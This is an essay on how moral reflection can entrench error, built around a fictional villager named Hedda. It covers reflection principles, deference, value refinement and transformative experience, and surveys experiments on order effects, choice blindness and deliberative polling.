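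Briggs's rule follows from the probability calculus, and D is calculated from Hedda's present opinions about what the later evidence would support, so she can't break the rule by choosing a bad value for D. Because of her own rule about interested parties, the second Hedda will think that a winter of listening to outsiders would distort her judgement. She will assign a large D and ignore the forecast, while still satisfying Briggs's rule. For the same reason, she may assign no distortion to a winter spent with the elders.

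Briggs also argues that the betting argument reveals self-doubt, which is less serious than incoherence. Someone who thinks LSQ will make her overconfident doubts her later self, and a trader can exploit that later self, but her present opinions may still be coherent. Briggs proposes a test to distinguish the two, based on what a person can coherently suppose. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, a reply to Briggs, accepts the need for a distinction but argues that this test's standard for coherence is too strict and that it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

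Van Fraassen kept the principle and argued that the counterexamples are incomplete. Some describe a person who will no longer have opinions in the full sense, because a drug or a hypnotist will be in control. In the rest, he thinks, the person treats her future opinions too much as events to forecast, like the weather. In his example, a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism and that she will have this deficiency for the next five years. Instead of simply forecasting her conversion, she should say that, now she has been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. Similarly, people whose chilblains ache before rain learn, if the condition worsens, to expect rain only when the pain is greater than before.

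This is good advice for someone who can recognise the distorting influence. If Hedda knows that she always agrees with the elders after a good dinner, she can wait until morning to decide what she thinks. But van Fraassen asks her to commit to ways of changing her mind that she now considers rational, and the second Hedda considers her rule about interested parties rational. She can make the commitment sincerely, keep it all winter and become more attached to her mistake.

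### Letting someone else decide

Another approach is to ask what Hedda would let her later self do. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose in *Deference Done Better* that you defer to someone when you would rather make any decision using their opinions than your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that deferring in this sense is equivalent to expecting the other person's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure.

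Their account corrects a problem with the original principle. A wise adviser may be unsure whether she is the best person to ask, and only 70% confident, say, that her own opinions are the expert ones. If you assume that they are, you become certain of something she doubts, so you can't match her opinions exactly. In this setting, the strict principle rules out deferring to anyone you think might have such doubts. It would disqualify a version of Hedda who has reflected well and still wonders whether she has made a mistake, but might not disqualify one who is sure that she has reached the ideal.

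The usual repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this repair is too weak. They describe an expert who always assigns only 20% probability to whichever of two possibilities is true. If she learned that she was the expert, she could infer that the possibility she thinks unlikely is the true one, and become certain of it. You could infer the same from her opinions. The repaired rule therefore counts you as deferring to her, even though you know that she would lose every bet on the question and nobody would let her make decisions for them.

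People can also defer to someone on some subjects but not others. Dorst and colleagues give the example of trusting a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Hedda can let her spring self decide where to build a bridge, because she expects to know more about rivers by then, and still refuse to let that later self decide who may cross it.

That seems a better question than whether Hedda trusts her later self in general. But if she is already trapped in self-reinforcing error, she may give the wrong adviser authority to decide for her.

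### What changes when the subject is a value?

The argument so far treats Hedda's view of outsiders as a belief that could be true or false. If realism is correct, it is straightforwardly such a belief, and her expected credence matters only as far as her reading helps her find the truth. If idealising subjectivism is correct, her reading is a rough guide to what she would value after ideal reflection, and she should defer to it only as far as it resembles that reflection.

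Things are different if she simply expects to care about something else. In van Fraassen's own example, a boy called Pierino will give three marbles for one block today, but knows that in a year he will give three blocks for one marble. A trader gives him a block for three marbles now and sells the marbles back next year for nine blocks. Pierino ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen says Pierino can avoid such losses only if his present valuation lies within the range of valuations he thinks he may have later.

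This gives Pierino a good reason not to treat today's exchange rate as the only one that matters. But he doesn't need to start enjoying marbles more today, because he could keep them in a box until he wants them. A person who expects her tastes to change can often plan for each period according to the tastes she will have then.

Hedda can't do this with the man on the road. If she walks past now and only starts caring about him in spring, it will be too late to set his leg. If she helps him now, the burden falls on her present self. Unlike Pierino's two tastes, her two values conflict over how to treat the same person at the same time.

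Subjectivists disagree about whether a reason Hedda will have later counts now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer reports Derek Parfit's argument that subjectivism can't explain why future reasons have authority in the present. Shemmer thinks Parfit overstated this but was right that future reasons sometimes have such authority. Some subjectivists hold that only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons. On that view, Hedda's future concern for outsiders gives her a reason to help one tonight only if it bears on something she already wants, such as not being ashamed of herself in spring.

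She might want to avoid that shame without trusting the person who will feel it. Gandhi, who would refuse the murder pill, wouldn't start hating people early just because he expected someone to slip it to him. A predicted change in values can therefore be a reason to act on the new values early, if the change would be a correction, or to prevent it, if it would be a corruption. She can't tell which it would be from the expected average.

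It is also unclear what Hedda should average when she is predicting a value. She could have a credence of 0.75 that the man's pain counts fully, or she could be certain that it counts three quarters as much as a neighbour's. Either belief may lead her to the same choice on the road, but only the first gives her a reason to keep asking which view is right.

### Deferring to an ideal self

Hedda could avoid some of these problems by deferring to an ideal self instead of the one she will actually become. In *Whose expected value?*, Jesse Clifton (2025) suggests a version of this. On the usual Bayesian account, an expected value depends on somebody's beliefs, yet effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, often speak of "the" expected value of a project as if it were an objective fact. Clifton proposes treating "the" expected value as the one that an ideal version of us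 would assign, with the same evidence but vastly greater powers of reasoning.

We don't know what this ideal agent would think, but we can form expectations about it. Under Clifton's principle of Ideal Reflection, you should expect one project to do more good than another if and only if you expect the ideal agent's estimate for it to be higher. If a charity looks excellent to you, but you are quite unsure what the ideal agent would think after considering everything you have missed, you shouldn't treat your first impression as your final estimate.

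This resembles the law of total expectation, a theorem of probability that underlies the ordinary principle for someone who expects to learn more evidence. But Clifton points out that the ideal agent has better reasoning and no extra evidence, so the theorem doesn't establish that an agent should defer to its ideal self. Anyone defending that deference has to explain why better reasoning deserves it.

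The elders can't drug or flatter an ideal agent, so Christensen's counterexample doesn't apply. But Hedda still has to guess what an ideal agent would conclude. If she thinks ideal reasoners ignore interested parties, she will imagine one that agrees with her about the outsiders. Deferring to it will then give her opinion more authority without changing it.

Clifton also doubts that there is only one ideal, and cites Carlsmith's argument that no single process of reflection is privileged. Suppose one reasonable idealisation would make Hedda 0.9 confident that the man's pain counts equally, another would make her 0.2 confident, and nothing settles which is right. She can't average the two without deciding how much weight each deserves. Her expectation may then be indeterminate, so she may be unable to say whether helping him is better than walking on. Clifton thinks people who took the ideal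 agent seriously might become far less certain about the effects of their projects, perhaps to the point of having no idea which are better.

One reader replied that the principle fits both realism and anti-realism, but is too broad to be very informative by itself. It doesn't specify what people should value or guarantee that they can rank outcomes. Effective altruists get practical advice from it only after adding such a ranking. Clifton had already asked whether people inclined to abandon the principle should still defer to some reasoners who are better than they are, though not ideal. Hedda probably should. She can see that someone who had checked who built the road would know more than she does, even if she doesn't know what a perfect reasoner would think.

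This kind of humility might make a trap easier to escape, because Hedda would remember that there may be considerations she can't yet imagine. But it doesn't justify waiting until she has imagined them, because walking past the man is also a choice, and it affects him the same way however uncertain she is.

### How acting can preserve a mistake

Acting on present values can prevent the experience that would change them. Suppose the valley used to share its harvest work with outsiders. The practice would be worth 0.8 a year to Hedda by her own standards, but she thinks it would be worth only 0.3. Working with neighbours alone is worth 0.5, as she knows from long experience. She therefore works only with neighbours every year and gets the 0.5 she expects. This is 0.3 a year less than she could have had, but she sees no sign of her mistake.

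If she had instead overestimated the shared harvest, she would have tried it and been disappointed. An agent tends to correct its overestimates this way, but it may never try an option that it underestimates.

Trying something she expects to be worse might still be worthwhile. Suppose Hedda thinks there is a 20% chance that the shared harvest is worth 0.8 and an 80% chance that it is worth 0.175, which gives her average of 0.3. One trial would show which is true. She expects to lose 0.2 on average in the year of the trial, but has a 20% chance of gaining 0.3 in every later year. The trial is therefore worthwhile on average if at least four harvests follow it. If she gives the better possibility only a 1% chance, with her average still at 0.3, at least 67 harvests must follow. If she is certain that the practice is worth 0.3, no number of later harvests would make the trial worthwhile. Her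 average estimate is the same in all three cases, so her confidence is what keeps her from testing it.

Economists have studied a similar pattern in games. In a self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described in 1993, each player does what is best given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs fit everything she observes. But her beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if she did something else. Suppose Hedda never offers outsiders a bed because she believes they would steal from her, and they never ask for one because they believe she would set the dogs on them. Both beliefs could be false, but neither side will see evidence against its belief while everyone keeps acting this way.

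Trying new things may not be enough if the agent never considers the right explanation. In Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's 2016 account, people who consider only false models settle on the one that best fits the evidence their own actions produce, and then act on it.

For example, suppose outsiders return 80% of favours when Hedda trusts them and 30% when she is guarded, demanding a deposit and watching them closely. She assumes their level of honesty is fixed, whatever she does, and she is guarded if she thinks they return fewer than half of all favours. After 100 guarded dealings, they have returned 30 favours, so she puts their honesty at 30% and stays guarded.

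Now suppose she tries trusting them ten times, and they return eight favours. Because she thinks there is only one rate to estimate, she combines the results, gets 38 out of 110, or about 35%, and goes back to demanding deposits. At these rates she would need 67 trusting dealings before her estimate rose above half. If she had kept separate records, ten might have been enough to make her doubt her assumption. If she had happened to begin by trusting outsiders, she would have seen them return 80% of favours and carried on trusting them, still wrongly assuming that there was only one rate.

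Values add a further difficulty, because Hedda has to judge the results of a trial by some standard. Her mistake in the harvest example was about what she would get by her own standards. If those standards are mistaken, a trial may confirm them. If she tried the shared harvest and counted only the valley's grain, she would miss the main benefit to the outsiders, however often she repeated the trial.

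### Is it better to refine one's values first?

These examples suggest that Hedda should think harder before she settles into a habit. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a theorem that supports this. Their theorem is a counterpart to I. J. Good's result that, under broad conditions, a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing.

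In the leading example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. Dividing it seems to mean that one person gains whatever the other loses. After thinking about what they want, they realise that the arborist cares about the seeds and the baker about the rind. "Divide the orange" covers several different actions, and one of them, giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker, is much better for both.

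London and Mohseni model refinement as splitting an action into more specific ones. Suppose splitting one action gives two versions that the agent will value at u₁ and u₂, and that q is the probability of the first version if she performs the original action without choosing between them. Their main condition, the Refinement Reflection Principle, is that her present valuation U₀ equals her expectation of the refined average:

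U₀ = E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂].

She must also think it possible that u₁ and u₂ will differ, and both versions must have nonzero probability. Under these conditions, she expects to do strictly better by refining first, because she can then choose the larger of the two numbers, which is greater than their average whenever they differ.

Suppose Hedda values "help the man" at 0.5. Thinking about it might lead her to distinguish carrying him to a doctor from leaving him in a hut for his own people to find. She thinks she is equally likely to end up valuing these at 0.8 and 0.2, respectively, or at 0.4 and 0.6. If she acts without further thought, she thinks she is equally likely to do either, so the expected value is 0.5, the average of each pair. But if she thinks first, she can choose the better option, which will be worth 0.8 or 0.6, so the expected value is 0.7.

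Thinking also takes time, and the man is in pain, so a winter of refinement is plainly too long. London and Mohseni show that if each round of refinement brings a smaller gain than the one before but the same loss, she should stop when the next round's loss would exceed its expected gain. If three rounds would bring gains of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and a loss of 0.08 each, she should stop after two, with a net gain of 0.14.

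In the model, an agent also doesn't always have to give up a value when two of her values conflict, as cultures and freedom did for the community that takes its daughters out of school. London and Mohseni show that if she thinks some more specific option might be best by both values, refinement has a chance of finding it. For example, the community might teach its language and rituals in the evenings while the girls stay at school. If she finds such an option, she doesn't have to decide how much each value counts.

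The theorem offers limited reassurance because its conditions exclude only one kind of refinement that corrupts a person's values. If Hedda expects a winter with the elders to lower her valuation of helping the man from 0.5 to 0.3 on average, the Refinement Reflection Principle fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

But a refinement can satisfy all the stated conditions and still corrupt her. Suppose Hedda would value the doctor at 0.8 and the hut at 0.2 if she saw both options clearly with her starting values. After a winter with the elders, she will value the doctor at 0.2 and the hut at 0.8. The average is 0.5 either way, so the principle holds, and the two valuations differ, as the theorem requires. She will choose the hut and count it as a gain of 0.3 over that average, although by her starting values it is a loss of 0.3.

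This case doesn't contradict the theorem, which measures the result by the values Hedda has after refinement. By those values, she has done better. London and Mohseni exclude such cases. They say that they are modelling a more precise specification of commitments the agent already endorses, and they set aside experiences that transform her preferences. If reflection only makes Hedda's existing commitments more precise, she has good reason to reflect before acting. But she can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular winter's reflection will do only that.

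London and Mohseni rightly warn that acting on an unrefined view can entrench it, as Hedda's harvests and deposits entrenched hers. Their advice to treat one's present values as provisional also seems sound, but Hedda would still have to decide whom to listen to.

### Experiences that change the judge

London and Mohseni set aside what L. A. Paul called transformative experiences in a 2014 book. These teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, and they change what she cares about. Paul's best-known real example is becoming a parent. Someone without children may be unable to imagine what it will be like to love her own child, and by the time she judges her decision to have one, she will love that child.

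Spending a winter over the pass could be such an experience for Hedda. If so, she can't work out how much weight to give her later opinion, because the evidence for it includes something she can't yet imagine. Briggs's formula needs a value for D, and she may have no good way of choosing one. The refinement theorem assumes that she can describe how her valuations might turn out, and she may not be able to do that either.

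Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, thinks the problem is less severe. She denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine beforehand. Even if they were, she argues, a woman could still decide rationally by relying on what other people say about their value. She also considers the objection that parents are glad their children exist, which may distort what they say about the choice. A parent can reasonably be glad that a particular child exists, but this doesn't show that having a child was the better decision.

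The same objection applies to what Hedda hears about the winter. Someone who has made close friends over the pass will be glad she went, and someone who spent the winter learning the elders' stories will be glad she stayed. If Hedda expects to be glad either way, that gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. Her expected values don't settle the choice either, because they depend on where she goes. She might expect to give equality a credence of 0.9 after a winter with the outsiders and 0.1 after a winter with the elders.

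Hedda could ask people who have lived on both sides. They would know things she can't learn from the elders or from her own imagination, and Harman's argument gives her a reason to listen. But she would have to be careful, because the valley women most changed by a winter over the pass may have stayed there, and she may meet only those it hardly changed.

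## Does reflection correct people's moral mistakes in experiments?

Psychologists have studied people reflecting on moral questions, usually for a few minutes and occasionally for several days. Unlike in experiments on arithmetic, researchers can't mark an answer wrong without taking a side. One way around this is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions, and see whether the answers change too. If they do, some people's answers depend on an influence they would probably reject, whichever answer is right.

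### Which case comes first

Suppose a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In a case called Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path, which will kill him. Many people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the man. The standard explanation of the difference is the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect.

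Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like this to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. Of the philosophers who read Push first, 73% rated the two acts equally good or bad, compared with 54% of those who read Switch first. People who had just condemned pushing tended to condemn diverting too, but people who had just accepted diverting didn't then accept pushing. Philosophers were as susceptible to this order effect as the comparison groups. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) reports the same asymmetry in earlier research, where order affects only judgments of acts that people normally accept, and only when they have just condemned something else.

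Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked whether using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that the order of the cases affected philosophers' answers to this general question too. The effect was larger when a second pair of cases, about moral luck, pushed in the same direction. (A typical moral luck case compares two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody.) The table gives the share of philosophers who endorsed the doctrine, including the results of a follow-up study in 2015:

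| Philosophers and cases | Order that encourages different ratings | Order that encourages equal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, one pair | 62% | 46% |
| 2012, two pairs | 70% | 28% |
| 2012, two pairs, ethicists with PhDs | 62% | 29% |
| 2015, one pair | 59% | 62% |

Assuming the groups in the second row were otherwise alike, at least 42% of the philosophers would have answered differently if they had read the same cases in another order. All of them had read every case before answering. Similarly, Hedda's conclusions depended on whether she applied her tidying rule or her cruelty rule first.

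One reader of Schwitzgebel's summary objected that looking for a principle to explain one's judgements about cases is a respectable way of doing ethics. It is also a large part of reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that someone may reach a true principle this way and defend it well. But if the order in which she sees the cases largely determines which principle she endorses, her judgements can't have come from a steady commitment to that principle.

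### Asking people to think harder

The follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether reflection would help. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and imagine how they would respond to different versions of each case, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, twice as long as the other participants.

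Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that the instruction to reflect reduced this effect, though their sample was large enough to detect a fairly small reduction. But the instruction did make people more likely to see a moral difference between their two cases. Only 39% of those who received it rated the cases equally, compared with 54% of the rest.

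The participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 32% of those who read about this kind of choice in terms of lives saved preferred the gamble, compared with 79% of those who read about it in terms of deaths. For the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%. Some psychologists suspect that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which could make the different answers reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because the wording affected experts on the problem just as much, and they presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

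Familiarity with the cases didn't reduce the effect of their order, and neither did claiming expertise or a stable opinion about them. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the boxcar cases equally when they saw them in one order and 56% did in the other. The shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though that difference could be due to chance.

However, the 2015 study didn't reproduce the effect of order on endorsement of the doctrine of the double effect (last row of the table). This matters because a principle adopted by accident could distort later judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that, unlike in the original study, participants had by then read the disease cases but not the moral luck cases, and half had been told to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who didn't know of the earlier research took a version close to the original, too few for a useful comparison.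 The evidence that order affects judgements about particular cases is stronger, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on Daily Nous, says that later work has confirmed this effect among philosophers.

Critics have questioned what the order effects mean. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that someone may learn something from the first case that reasonably changes her view of the second. Schwitzgebel thinks this is unlikely for experts reading a familiar problem. Regina Rini finds it odd that experts should need a fresh reaction, since a philosopher who has taught the boxcar cases for years could remember what she thinks. She suggests that the people who shifted may not be those who rely on such judgements in their work. The 2015 results count against this somewhat, but they depend on people's own reports of how stable their opinions are.

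Schwitzgebel accepts that reading two cases in one sitting probably has no lasting effect on a philosopher's beliefs. An opinion that changes so easily is nearly the opposite of a trapped one, but it becomes more dangerous if she bases further conclusions on it before it changes back. Suppose a long argument relies on ten judgements, each with a 16% chance of coming out differently if the cases are read in another order. If these chances are independent, the chance that none of the ten depends on the order is only about 17%.

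### Defending the opposite view

The second Hedda became more confident by finding arguments for what she already believed. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test whether people would also find arguments for what they had just rejected. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to combat terrorism.

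The first page of the survey had a slip of paper glued over some of the statements. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard's back and exposed different statements underneath. Two of the statements she went on to discuss now meant the opposite of what she had rated, but her ratings were unchanged. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from monitoring email seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked the participant to read her answers aloud and explain them.

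Participants noticed a little under half of the reversals, including those they mentioned only when the experimenter questioned them afterwards. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one reversal. Three raters judged transcripts of the explanations without knowing the speakers' original answers. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

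People were more likely to notice a reversal when their rating had been extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of reversals when it had been at either end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than anyone else. But politically active people noticed more than others when the statements were about current issues.

Some participants may have noticed the trick and been too embarrassed to mention it. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people there was no hurry and that nobody would judge their opinions, and by asking increasingly direct questions at the end. They also found it implausible that so many people were faking surprise when they saw how the trick worked.

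The ratings may not have captured what people really thought, but the participants then argued sincerely and often fluently for the reversed position, so it is hard to say which view was the real one. Either way, being able to give good reasons for an opinion is weak evidence that those reasons led to it. Hedda's theory of reciprocity may just be what an intelligent person comes up with when asked to explain a view she believes she holds.

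Hall and colleagues also suggest a more favourable interpretation. Many of the questions were difficult, and a person who can see the case for the other side may be more open to changing her mind than one who notices every reversal. If so, the results make traps look less likely.

### Does the new view last?

The people in the park learned about the trick straight away, so nobody could tell whether their new opinions would have lasted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before explaining the trick. In their first experiment, 140 people recruited on a Swedish university campus rated political proposals on a tablet, using a scale from 0 to 100. The tablet then showed each person four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half the participants only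 had to confirm their answers, while the rest also had to explain them.

Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own. When they rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later, 73% of their new ratings in these accepted cases were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answers. After a week, 41% still were. About 12% of the unaltered answers had also crossed the midpoint by then, so the alterations can't account for the whole 41%. When participants noticed and corrected an alteration, their later ratings were no more likely to cross the midpoint than if the answer had not been altered.

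Giving reasons made the effect larger. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who had explained it shifted about 10 points further than those who had only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the main results. In that experiment, people who did better on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more of the false answers, but political involvement made no difference.

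If a reliable-looking record shows that you supported a policy ten minutes ago, you can reasonably think you had some reason to. These participants went wrong by treating the arguments they then produced as new support for the policy, when they had produced them only because of the record. The second Hedda could make the same mistake if she reread her diary each winter and wrote a new defence of whatever it contained.

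The effect also weakened over the week. Allowing for ordinary changes of mind, the share of accepted answers that had crossed the midpoint fell from about 62% to 29%. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be about 1% after five weeks. But it might have levelled off at 20% and stayed there for years. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which happened, and only the second would leave people with a lasting error.

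### Adjusting the evidence to fit the verdict

People can also reach a stable conclusion by changing how they assess the considerations on each side. In 1999, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked students to judge a lawsuit in which a company accused an investor of damaging it with a message on an online bulletin board. Before reading about the case, the students gave their opinions on several general points relevant to it, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. These opinions had little to do with one another. After reaching a verdict, the students had shifted their opinions on most of the points towards the side they chose.

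Psychologists call this a coherence shift. It began while the students were still making up their minds, so they weren't just defending a verdict they had announced. In a 2016 review, Holyoak and Derek Powell argued that ordinary moral reasoning works in much the same way, with people adjusting their principles, their beliefs about the facts and their judgements about cases to fit one another.

This resembles reflective equilibrium, but people do it quickly and without noticing. If Hedda leans towards the valley's view, she may come to think that outsiders contribute less, that reciprocity matters more and that the pedlar wasn't badly hurt. She may then count these as three separate reasons for her conclusion, even though her leaning influenced all three. A person who wrote down her opinion on each point before she started reflecting could see afterwards how far her opinions had moved.

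A famous 1979 experiment seemed to show that people can judge even balanced evidence by standards that make it support what they already think. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and criticised the methods of the other. They also said that reading the evidence had strengthened their opinions.

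The first of these findings has held up better than the second, which relied on the students' own estimates of how much their views had changed. Such estimates aren't always accurate. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues again found that people reported becoming more extreme, but ratings of their opinions from before and after showed little sign of it. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three much larger survey experiments, one of them modelled on the capital punishment study. On average, people on both sides moved slightly in the direction of the evidence they read, even when it contradicted their views.

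So people often hold opposing evidence to a higher standard without ignoring it. This slows correction but doesn't rule it out, as in the model where Hedda had a small chance each round of recovering a lost value. Also, whether the death penalty deters murder is a factual question. Someone might accept that it doesn't and still support the death penalty because she thinks murderers deserve to die.

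### Can a good argument change someone's mind?

One widely cited experiment suggested that people respond to good moral arguments if they have time to think. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, asked people to judge consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, which most people condemn strongly. Some read a weak argument that it was acceptable because it would increase the amount of love in the world. Others read a stronger argument that people feel disgust at incest because inbreeding is dangerous, and that these siblings had avoided the danger by using contraception. The stronger argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people who had extra time to consider it.

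A paper with the same main title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), reports two attempts to replicate this with Czech students, who got either no extra time or two extra minutes to think. In the first, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the extra time made a detectable difference. In the second, with 717, the stronger argument had a very small advantage, which was no larger among students who got the extra time.

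The original paper also reported that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas after working through puzzles designed to make them reflect. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to reproduce the paper's findings, and in at least one of them the puzzles didn't lead to more utilitarian answers. In any case, only someone who already accepts utilitarianism would count more utilitarian answers as a correction.

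More recent work suggests reflection can move people in a different direction. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. This might be an improvement if the norms are good. If Hedda thought about her reasons this way, she might follow the valley's norms more closely.

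A single vivid case can change people's moral views more effectively than an argument. In two experiments published in 2015, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel gave people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks doing what produces the most good would be wrong. After judging the case, participants endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted at least several hours.

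The first Hedda's memory of the pedlar helped to correct her principle in this way. In the 2012 study of philosophers, people also changed a principle to fit a case, but the order of the cases had influenced their judgements. Changing a principle to fit a case can therefore correct a mistake or spread one, depending on whether the judgement about the case is right. A utilitarian might say that Horne and colleagues had persuaded people to give up a true belief. Their experiment also used a case that provokes a strong reaction in almost everyone, whereas Hedda's feeling about the pedlar was faint.

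### Several days with other people

Deliberative polls give people much more time to reflect and better discussion partners. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, in which organisers survey a sample of the public, invite them to spend a few days discussing the issues, and then survey them again. Participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with each other.

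In 2019, more than 500 registered American voters met for a long weekend to discuss five major political issues. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) compared them with a control group that answered the same questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and came to dislike each other less.

These results are encouraging because the participants heard directly from people they might otherwise have dismissed. But the results don't show which part of the weekend changed participants' views. Participants learned facts, met opponents, heard expert answers and had a moderator to keep the discussion civil. They may have changed their views on immigration, for instance, because they learned how the system works, without changing their minds about what anyone owes to immigrants. Agreement also doesn't show that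 both groups moved closer to the truth, since they could have met halfway between a right answer and a wrong one.

The method depends on whom the organisers invite. A national sample includes both Republicans and Democrats, so each side hears from the other. If the valley's elders organised a poll, they would probably invite a representative sample of the valley's residents, who would not hear from anyone who had lain injured on its road.

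### From a long weekend to ideal reflection

Defenders of idealised reflection can reply that these experiments involve the weaknesses that idealisation removes. An ideal agent would have a perfect memory, so no false record could mislead her about what she used to think. She could consider the boxcar cases in both orders and notice that her answers differed. People with stronger analytical skills were more likely to catch false answers, which gives this reply some support.

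An ideal agent could notice an inconsistency without knowing how to resolve it, though. In the 2015 study, everyone read about one disaster described in terms of lives saved and another in terms of deaths. Their choices in the second case were closer to an even split than those of people who read that description first. Many may have been trying to stay consistent with their earlier answer, but they didn't all reach the same answer. An ideal agent who compared both descriptions would still need some reason to prefer the cautious choice or the gamble.

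None of these results is evidence that people fall into traps, either. The philosophers' answers were too unstable to count as trapped. The Swedish participants kept some of their accidental opinions for a week, but nobody challenged those opinions in the meantime. The students who read about capital punishment applied a harsher standard to opposing evidence, but later work suggests that such evidence still moves people a little. To demonstrate a trap, researchers would have to follow participants for far longer, expose them repeatedly to good objections, and have some independent reason to think the participants' views were wrong.

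Outside the laboratory, political opinions seem much harder to change. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study that followed people for almost four decades and found that their party loyalties stayed the same, while only a minority of their other attitudes fluctuated. People who can argue against their own views in a tablet experiment may still vote the same way all their lives. This may be largely because they go home to the same friends, newspapers and habits, which remind them what they think. If so, Hedda's view of outsiders may be less secure than it appears, and a winter alone with her books could change it in either direction, although in the valley her neighbours would talk her back into it by spring.

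## How could a trapped reflection be detected?

The second Hedda can't find her mistake by checking her views against her standards, because they agree. But she could examine how she reached those views, or ask someone else to. Six kinds of check might help by turning up signs that the reflection went wrong or that its standards now screen out correction, though none of them proves that a conclusion is false. Researchers have tried versions of some of these checks on language models, whose reasoning is easier to record and repeat than a person's.

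### Run the reflection again

If Hedda could start over with slightly different values, or encounter the same books, people and arguments in a different order, she might sometimes reach a different view of outsiders. That would show her that her conclusion depended on where she started or what she encountered first. A real person can't forget what she has learned, so in practice someone would have to compare several people who started out similar, or run copies of a simulated mind.

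Say that Hedda has ten things to consider, one of which is her rule about interested parties, and that she gives up the discount only if she comes to that rule last. There are more than 3.6 million possible orders, and the rule comes last in a tenth of them. If she tries twenty orders at random, the chance that she never hits one of these is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Smaller basins of attraction are much easier to miss:

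| Share of runs that would end elsewhere | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

The most common end point needn't be the right one. In this example, nine orders in ten lead to the discount, so taking the majority result would confirm it. The result also depends on who chooses the starting points. If every simulated Hedda grows up in the valley, the runs won't show what she would have concluded had she grown up elsewhere.

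More runs also won't expose a bias that all the runs share. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) found something like this in *Illusions of reflection*, when they asked eight language models to write four trick questions each, without copying published ones. Their example was a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. An automatic check identified the failures, and the model then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself some advice and tried again.

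The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But 85% of the second attempts that failed did so in the same way as the first, for example by copying a published puzzle again. Chance alone would have produced a match 75% of the time, because a few kinds of failure were very common. Trying again without advice worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice, so the extra attempt itself probably accounts for much of the improvement. Models sold for their reasoning ability improved no more than the others.

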